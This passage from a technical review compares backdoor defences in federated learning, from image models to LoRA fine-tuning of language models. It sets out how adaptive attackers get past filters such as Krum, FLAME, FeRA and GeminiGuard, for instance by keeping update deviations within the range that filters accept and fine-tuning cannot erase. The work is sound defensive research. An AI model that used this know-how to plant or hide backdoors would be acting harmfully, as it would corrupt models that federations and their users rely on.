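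Each defence therefore has a threshold. Let a filter stop every backdoor with a deviation above $\delta_1$, and let a removal defence erase every backdoor with a deviation below $\delta_2$. A backdoor can survive both only if

$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1$$

Suppose that $\delta_1 = 5$ and $\delta_2 = 3$. The filter alone allows deviations up to 5, and fine-tuning alone allows any deviation of 3 or more. Together they allow only deviations from 3 to 5. If a stricter filter lowered $\delta_1$ to 2, the two defences together would block all deviations. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some real pairs of defences do this.

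An attacker who knows the thresholds can still get past two filters. If one filter rejects deviations of 5 or more and the other rejects deviations of 4 or more, any update that deviates by less than 4 passes both. A stricter threshold shrinks this range, but any filter that accepts at least one update has to allow some deviation.

The argument rests on observations about how defences behave, and it does not account for how large a deviation a backdoor needs. An update with a tiny deviation will pass a filter but may be too weak to plant a backdoor. If the smallest effective deviation were larger than $\delta_1$, the filter alone would be enough. The theory also assumes that only distance matters, although a pure cosine check does not measure length and can accept an update far from the honest average.

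### How many attackers defeat each defence

Fenaux and colleagues tested seven existing or single-purpose defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 20 clients. Their attacker knows everything described earlier, including the honest clients' updates from the current round. The table shows the smallest number of malicious clients that defeated each defence, averaged over three runs. The median of means splits clients into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages for each parameter. The fine-tuning method is a version of super-fine-tuning, which varies the learning rate sharply. Without a cap on each step, the high rates often destroyed the federated model.

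| Defence | Malicious clients needed | ASR with that number | ASR with eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 1 | 87.5% | 98.7% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 98.3% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 99.3% |

Main accuracy stayed between 76% and 88% in these tests, so the attacks would not have been obvious from the model's ordinary performance. FLAME's result with two attackers is much weaker than the others. The paper treats an ASR below 50% as safe when it chooses how long to fine-tune, and the ASR for FLAME was only just above that level.

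FLAME already combines clustering by angle, clipping and noise, but this gave it little protection. According to the theory, clustering and clipping both counter large deviations, and noise helps when there are few attackers. This leaves FLAME exposed to small deviations from a larger group of attackers.

The ranking also depends on the data. With non-IID data (α = 0.5), it took four attackers to defeat FLAME and two to defeat Multi-Metrics. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, it took eight and four respectively. One attacker was enough to defeat Krum in all three settings.

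These numbers are for a worst case. A real malicious client does not normally see the honest updates before sending its own, so it might need more accomplices. However, a failed attack does not prove that a better one would fail. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the small network they used for MNIST left less room to hide a backdoor, but their attack may also have been poorly suited to FLAME.

They did not test AlignIns. They argue that an update could carry a backdoor while its length, its overall direction and the signs of its largest entries stay ordinary. They designed such an attack but did not run it. They expect it to work because AlignIns detects outliers, as Krum and Multi-Metrics do. That is plausible, but AlignIns measures different properties from those two defences, so its vulnerability to an adaptive attacker remains a prediction. They make a similar prediction about MESAS,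 a filter that uses many parameter measures and was designed with adaptive attackers in mind, but its code is not public.

AlignIns may fail even without an adaptive attacker. In Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, it kept ASR below 1% against four fixed attacks, but ASR averaged about 34% against the other two, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Those figures are consistent with the filter working in two runs out of three and failing completely in the third.

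### Combining a filter with fine-tuning

Fenaux and colleagues then added their fine-tuning method to each of the filters and averaging rules. The table gives the results on IID CIFAR-10. For combinations that eight attackers could not defeat, it lists the attack success rate (ASR) those eight reached.

| Defence, with fine-tuning added | Malicious clients needed alone | Needed with fine-tuning | ASR | Main accuracy |
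|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

One attacker was enough to defeat either Krum or fine-tuning alone, but eight could not defeat the two together. The theory predicts this if Krum forces the attacker to keep δ low enough for fine-tuning to erase the backdoor. The three successful combinations also worked on non-IID CIFAR-10 (ASRs of 12.6% to 37.9%) and MNIST (11.7% to 37.1%).

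Pairing the two kinds of defence is not always enough. Norm clipping and the median of means, for example, accept every update and only limit its effect, so several attackers together can probably still move the model further than fine-tuning can undo. This would leave $\delta_1$ above $\delta_2$.

The successful combinations also had limits. An ASR of 35.5% means the trigger still worked on about one image in three, whereas ordinary errors at that accuracy would give an ASR of only about 2%. Their main accuracy was 5 to 10 points below the undefended model's 84.6% with eight attackers.

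These experiments also give a cleaner comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks, because they tested the same defences against both. With eight malicious clients, Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning had an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.1% to 3.8% against four fixed attacks and 35.5% against the adaptive attack. For FLAME with fine-tuning, the ASR was 3.2% to 3.9% against the fixed attacks and 13.7% against the adaptive one.

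Even 35.5% may not be the worst case. Fenaux and colleagues reason that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on that filter with fine-tuning, because in both cases the attacker wants the largest δ that passes, so they did not design separate attacks for the combinations. Their reasoning assumes that only the size of a change determines whether it survives fine-tuning, but the durability of Neurotoxin's backdoors suggests that direction matters too. An attack designed to survive this fine-tuning method could do better than the ones they tried.

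A server cannot measure ASR because it does not know the trigger, so it must use main accuracy alone to decide when to stop fine-tuning. In the method's favour, the point with the highest main accuracy also kept ASR below 50% in all twelve cases checked.

### Whether a feature check can close the gap

The combinations that withstood attackers who knew the defence pair a filter with a repair step. Pairing a parameter check with a feature check is different, because both look for clients that differ from the rest. Fenaux and colleagues group MASA, which tests how models behave on clean data, with Krum. By their reasoning, adding such a check to a parameter filter would still not protect against small deviations.

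A feature check could catch a malicious update even when its δ is small, because δ measures distance between parameters while the feature check measures activations. In the worked example from the theory section, a malicious change of norm 0.3 could alter the probe activations three times as much as the honest part of the update did.

Some evidence supports the reply. The representational dissimilarity filter described earlier found every attacker in a Fashion-MNIST test, even though the attackers kept their updates close to the average honest update. But those attackers had adapted only to a distance check on parameters and did not try to keep the models' outputs normal.

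An attacker who knows about the feature check must also keep the change in activations within a limit, which makes the attack harder but not necessarily impossible. In the same worked example, the added part raised the global model's trigger margin by 0.6 a round. Suppose that staying within the activation limit halves this to 0.3. If honest training does not lower the margin, a margin that starts at −6 reaches zero after 20 rounds instead of ten, so the feature check only delays the backdoor. If honest training lowers the margin by 0.4 a round, the original attack still gains 0.2 a round, but the restricted one loses 0.1 and never succeeds.

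The theory leaves open whether a feature check helps against small deviations. It does show that a second filter has to be justified by how much it restricts an attacker who knows about both filters, which only an experiment can measure. Nobody has published a test of FeRA or GeminiGuard, with or without a repair step, against the full-information attacker that Fenaux and colleagues used.

### Adaptive tests of FeRA and GeminiGuard

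Both filters' designers have tested them against adaptive attackers. Obioma and colleagues tested FeRA against an attacker who used a patch trigger, controlled the size and direction of updates, and introduced the attack gradually. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 10.92%, compared with 1.26% for the fixed version of the attack in their main experiments. On four other image datasets, it was between 0.12% and 0.46%.

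The attacker in this test tried to disguise only part of what FeRA measures. The description does not mention matching the variation in honest clients' activations or avoiding similarity to other attackers. That variation is FeRA's main feature signal and distinguishes it from ordinary parameter filters, yet the attacker who caused the rise to 10.92% apparently did not try to match it.

Obioma and colleagues argue that to evade FeRA fully, an attacker would have to suppress the size and variance of the activation changes while matching the directions and similarities of honest clients, and that this would weaken the backdoor. They did not test this claim. FeRA's main filter treats low variation as suspicious, so suppressing variation further would not help an attacker get past it. The attacker would need variation that is neither unusually low nor extremely high. The Anticipate attack, which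 was not designed against FeRA, got past the main filter in the ablation described earlier, but not past both filters.

The low ASRs on the other datasets are difficult to interpret because the paper gives no ASR for the adaptive attack without a defence. On MNIST, ordinary errors alone would produce an ASR of about 0.10%, close to the 0.12% in the test. FeRA may have stopped the attack completely, or the attack may have been too weak to plant a backdoor. The paper's results for fixed attacks support the second explanation, since FeRA left an ASR of 4.26% to 15.26% against them on MNIST-type datasets. An adaptive attack that does much worse than a fixed one does not show what a well-informed attacker could achieve.

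Lyu and colleagues designed a more relevant test for GeminiGuard. Their attacker's training penalised differences from honest clients in both the weights and the hidden-layer activations, so it targeted both stages of the filter. They ran it on several kinds of non-IID data. In runs without GeminiGuard, ASR was high, so the attack still worked despite the penalties. ASR fell sharply when GeminiGuard was added.

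This is the best available evidence that a combined filter can resist an attacker who adapts to both checks. But the results appear only in a figure, without exact values, so it is unclear how much of the backdoor remained or how the result compares with FeRA's 10.92%. The earlier doubts about how the GeminiGuard experiments calculated ASR may also apply here.

The attacker may also have been weaker than it sounds. It tried to stay close to the honest average, whereas GeminiGuard scores each client by its average maximum mean discrepancy from the other clients. These measures are related, but an update that does well on one does not necessarily do well on the other. A stricter test would have the attacker target the filter's actual score. It is unclear how the attacker knew the honest average, since the paper's threat model gives malicious clients no access to other clients' models.

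Neither paper tested its adaptive attack against the parameter check and the feature check separately, so it is unknown how much the second check helps against an informed attacker. The same is true for the fixed attacks in the previous section.

### How common realistic tests are

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 backdoor defences from leading AI and security conferences, most of them designed for centralised training. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, with 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. These figures contradict the review's introduction, which says that such tests almost never happen. The count does not distinguish strong tests from weak ones, so FeRA, GeminiGuard and SURA would all count, although their tests differ greatly in how much the attacker knew and controlled.

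Other testing choices also make the published defences look more effective than they might be in practice. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The five most commonly used attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. When Abad and colleagues ran 16 of the defences, only one worked well on ImageNet-1K. The others either left ASR high or severely reduced main accuracy.

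The review also found that only 9 of the 183 papers measured how well the attacks in their tests were hidden. Abad and colleagues recommend choosing attacks that hide in different places, not just using more attacks. Otherwise, a filter that checks both parameters and features could do well on a long list of attacks that can all be detected by the same one of those checks.

They also warn against relying only on the hardest tests. In their experiments, a simple patch trigger still had an ASR of 93.8% against a defence that screens data before training. Adaptive tests must therefore supplement fixed ones, because a defence designed for sophisticated attackers can still miss a basic attack.

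## What feature checks require of the server

A parameter check needs only the numbers that clients submit. To add a feature check, the server also needs sample data, a readable copy of every client's model, and time to run the samples through each model. Some federations cannot provide all of this, and the feature check becomes less reliable when the data is very uneven.

### Probe data

FeRA's 64 probe samples came from the CIFAR-10 test set, which matches the clients' data better than any data a real server is likely to have. Obioma and colleagues therefore repeated the Neurotoxin test with images from CIFAR-100 and varied the number of samples. Without a defence, ASR was about 95%.

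| Probe samples | ASR, CIFAR-10 probes | Main accuracy | ASR, CIFAR-100 probes | Main accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.63% | 85.8% | 4.15% | 81.9% |
| 64 | 1.35% | 87.3% | 3.64% | 84.5% |
| 128 | 1.16% | 89.2% | 2.63% | 86.2% |
| 512 | 0.74% | 90.2% | – | – |

With 64 samples, the substitute images raised ASR from 1.35% to 3.64%. Ordinary errors would account for about 1.4 points of the first figure and 1.7 of the second, so the filter let through a backdoor effect of roughly two points. Main accuracy fell by 2.8 points, which may matter more in practice. The paper calls the mismatch severe, but CIFAR-100 also consists of small colour photographs of animals and everyday objects, just in different classes. The mismatch would be much larger for a hospital network that had to use holiday photographs in place of X-rays.

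GeminiGuard uses 50 samples, and Lyu and colleagues tried more distant substitutes against the IBA attack. Replacing clothing images with handwritten Japanese characters changed ASR by less than 0.3 points under every data split. Replacing short social-media messages with film reviews raised it by at most 0.32 points. Either the activation stage works with almost any input, or it contributes so little that its input hardly matters. A run without that stage would show which, but the paper does not include one.

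Dao and colleagues object on privacy grounds to giving the server any clean data. This objection is strong when only the clients have suitable data, as with medical records, but weaker when public images will do, since these reveal nothing about any client. However, an attacker may guess which public data the server uses. In the previous section, the behaviour filter SURA failed only when the attacker knew which ten images the filter used.

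### Updates the server can read

Many federations use secure aggregation to prevent the server from seeing individual updates. In this protocol, clients disguise their updates so that the server can read only the total. In the simplest form, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose clients A and B share the number 5, A and C share 3, and B and C share 7.

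| Client | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | +5, +3 | 8.1 |
| B | 0.2 | −5, +7 | 2.2 |
| C | −0.9 | −3, −7 | −10.9 |
| Total | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct total without learning that C sent the unusual value. Real protocols do this for every parameter, with much larger random numbers.

Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) report in *Federated Learning in Practice* that Google has used secure aggregation to train language models for its Gboard keyboard and text-selection models for Android. The technique guards against a dishonest server, which could analyse individual updates to infer private details about the people who sent them. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) shows that a malicious server can use language-model updates to reconstruct text resembling the clients' training data.

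In their usual form, Krum, FLAME and the other parameter filters also require the server to have access to individual updates, but cryptographers have found ways to run some simple parameter checks on hidden updates.

### Parameter checks on encrypted updates

Length is the easiest property to check. A client can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that a statement about a hidden value is true without revealing the value. *Armadillo* (2025) combines such proofs with secure aggregation on a single server. With one efficient kind of proof, updates below one limit pass and updates above a higher limit fail, but those in between may do either, so the protocol cannot rely on it alone. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) limits both the largest entry and the overall length, without a separate proof for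 each parameter.

A cosine test is harder because it involves division. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Defense*, avoid this by having clients scale their models to length 1 before encryption. The cosine is then just a sum of products:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a}{\|a\|}\cdot\frac{b}{\|b\|}$$

Their system, DDFed, uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each round of filtering has four steps:

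1. Clients send their scaled models in encrypted form.
2. The server computes the encrypted cosine between the last layer of each model and that of the previous global model. It adds some noise so that clients cannot learn too much about each other from the scores.
3. The clients decrypt the scores and list the models that score above the mean, because the server cannot easily compare encrypted numbers.
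4. The server follows the majority of these lists and averages the chosen models, still encrypted.

On MNIST, with a small network of 225,000 parameters, a round took 12.4 seconds with DDFed and 10.3 seconds with plain averaging. Xu and colleagues tested only attacks meant to ruin accuracy, so the results do not show that an encrypted cosine test stops backdoors. If the scores are symmetric around their mean, the test's cut-off rejects about half of the clients even when all are honest. Because every client can decrypt, the server must not collude with any of them.

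A malicious client could also lie about the scaling. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients commit cryptographically to each entry of the scaled update and to the update's length before scaling, so they can prove that the scaled update has the right length, up to rounding.

### Why activations are harder to encrypt

To compute activations from an encrypted model, the server would have to run the entire network under encryption. A cosine needs one multiplication per parameter, followed by a sum. But each layer of a network multiplies the results of the layer before, and homomorphic encryption becomes slower as multiplications build up in sequence. ReLU units also compare each number with zero, and the server would have to approximate that comparison with additions and multiplications.

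A feature check also requires much more computation than a parameter check. The ResNet-18 commonly used for CIFAR-10 has about 11 million parameters and needs roughly half a billion multiplications per image. Running 64 probe images through it takes about 3,000 times as many multiplications as computing one cosine over the whole model. No one appears to have published a measurement of a full feature check on encrypted client models.

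Clients could instead compute the activations themselves and prove that they did so correctly, but they would have to see the probe samples. A more practical option is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The server's operator would then never see the individual models, if the hardware does not leak. CrowdGuard relies on such hardware. Obioma and colleagues suggest it for FeRA but did not use it in their experiments.

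### Running time

With ten clients and a ResNet-18, FeRA added about 6.4 seconds per round, or about 23% of the total round time. Computing the measures took 3.3 seconds and applying the filters took 3.0 seconds. The filters only rank ten clients and compare a few scores, so 3.0 seconds is surprisingly long, and better code could probably reduce it.

Obioma and colleagues give the cost for $C$ clients, $D$ hidden units and $P$ parameters as being of order

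$$C D^2 + C^2 P$$

The first term comes from the activations and the second from comparing every pair of models' parameters. With $C = 10$, $D = 512$ and $P$ = 11 million, the terms are about 2.6 million and 1.1 billion. By this formula, FeRA's parameter check takes far more computation than its feature check, but the formula omits running the probe samples through the models, which takes about 300 billion multiplications for ten ResNet-18s. Graphics processors do this quickly, and the work grows in proportion to the number of clients, while the number of pairwise comparisons grows with its square.

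Lyu and colleagues report much shorter times for GeminiGuard. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, the average time was 0.011 seconds with plain averaging and 0.035 with GeminiGuard. With two classes per client, it rose from 0.012 to 0.036. The filter roughly tripled the time in five of the six data splits. These figures are hard to believe as times for a full round, because the server would have had to cluster up to ten ResNet-50 models and run 50 images through each in about 0.02 seconds. The ratio is probably more informative than the absolute times, and comparing those times with FeRA's 6.4 seconds would be misleading.

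GeminiGuard compares both parameters and activations for every pair of clients. Ten clients form 45 pairs, but the 6,500 devices per round that Google used to train a Japanese keyboard model form about 21 million (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*). Under the older of the two systems that paper compares, 3,000 rounds took 38 days, or about 18 minutes each. FeRA's measurement, which took 3.3 seconds, would take 36 minutes per round on the same hardware if its time grew only in proportion to the number of clients. The server could spread the work over many machines or compare each client with a random sample of the others, though sampling might miss colluding attackers.

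The server also needs more memory. For plain averaging, it can add each update to a running total and then delete it. To filter updates, it has to keep all of them until it has decided which to accept. For 6,500 models with 10 million parameters each, that takes about 260 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. Keeping individual updates for longer also weakens the privacy benefit of combining them immediately.

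### Very uneven data and small networks

FeRA's average ASR rose to 7.63% at Dirichlet α = 0.1, mainly because of three of the eight attacks. Ordinary errors explain only about 2.2 points of that figure. ASR for the optimised A3FL trigger was still about 2%.

A likely reason is that honest clients begin to resemble attackers. At α = 0.1, many clients hold mostly one or two classes, and training on so few classes may change the activations uniformly, which FeRA treats as suspicious. The published false positive rates are all for α = 0.5, so they do not show how many honest clients the filter flagged at α = 0.1.

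Results were also worse on simple image datasets, for which Obioma and colleagues used networks with only two or three layers. The attack split its trigger among several clients.

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR with FeRA | Main accuracy with FeRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | 4.26% | 97.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 96.7% | 6.94% | 88.6% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 96.5% | 15.26% | 84.6% |

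FeRA still had the lowest ASR of the seven server rules in this comparison. On CIFAR-10, its ASR against the same type of attack was between 0.8% and 2.2%.

The paper attributes the weaker filtering to the shallow networks, whose last hidden layer has fewer units and so leaves less room for honest and malicious activations to differ. But in another of its experiments, on CIFAR-10, ASR was 1.36% with 64 units in that layer and 1.35% with 512, so a narrow layer alone did not weaken the filter. Network depth or the datasets could still explain the difference, and training a shallow network on CIFAR-10 would help separate the two.

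### Honest clients with rare data

If one hospital in a federation treats most of the patients with a rare disease, its model may develop features that no other client's model has, and a filter that looks for unusual activations may flag it. FeRA multiplies a flagged update by 0.1, so in a round with ten equally large clients, the hospital's weight would fall from 10% to 1%.

The probe set can make this worse if it contains no images of the disease. The server can then measure how the hospital's training changed the model's response to other images, but not what the model learned about the disease. Adding such images might help, but the server's operator would have to know in advance which rare cases matter.

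Main accuracy hardly reflects this harm, because rare cases make up little of the test set. FeRA's results give the overall share of honest clients flagged but don't identify which ones. Lyu and colleagues measure only ASR and main accuracy. A better test would report accuracy separately for the rarest classes and for the clients that the filter flags most often.

### Deployed systems

There appears to be no public report of a feature check running in a deployed federation. The two Google papers describe large production systems in detail, but neither mentions any backdoor filter.

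Google's newer system also changes what can be filtered, because phones upload encrypted training data instead of training models and sending updates. Programs inside trusted hardware on the server do the training. An attacker can still upload poisoned examples but can no longer edit a model's weights directly. The programs could in principle compare the effects of different users' data without showing them to Google's staff. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security limits.

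To protect privacy, these systems do limit each device's influence by clipping each contribution and adding noise. In one English keyboard model, the noise in any direction had a standard deviation roughly five times the largest contribution a single device could make, which would mask a single attacker's contribution well. But if 1% of the 6,500 devices in a round were malicious and all pushed in the same direction, their combined effect could be 65 times that largest contribution, far above the noise.

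### Language models

Phones cannot yet take part in federated training of large language models. The 2024 paper by Daly and colleagues puts the practical limit at about 10 to 20 million parameters. Companies or hospitals with their own servers can fine-tune larger models together, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). As *ProtegoFed* (2026) explains, the original weights $W$ stay fixed and clients train and send only two small matrices, $A$ and $B$:

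$$W' = W + BA$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries. If $A$ has eight rows and $B$ eight columns, they have 65,536 entries in total. A parameter check can work on these alone, but for a feature check the server has to combine each client's matrices with the full language model and run probe texts through the result, so the small update saves the server very little work.

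Recent defences for this setting mostly do not check features. The "probe" in *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) is a classifier that reads the LoRA updates, which makes it a parameter check. It also needs labelled examples of honest and malicious updates before training starts. *ProtegoFed* looks for poisoned examples in the clients' own data. *FedGraph* (2026) finds that backdoors remain highly effective in federated fine-tuning and that simple distance measures fail to separate malicious clients from honest ones. Its defence assumes that malicious updates are more alike than honest ones because attackers share a goal, so it would be of little use against a lone attacker.

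Simple distances fail, which is a reason to try activations, but no one seems to have published a test of a combined parameter and feature filter on a large language model. GeminiGuard's text experiments used a small recurrent network, and FeRA's experiments used only images.
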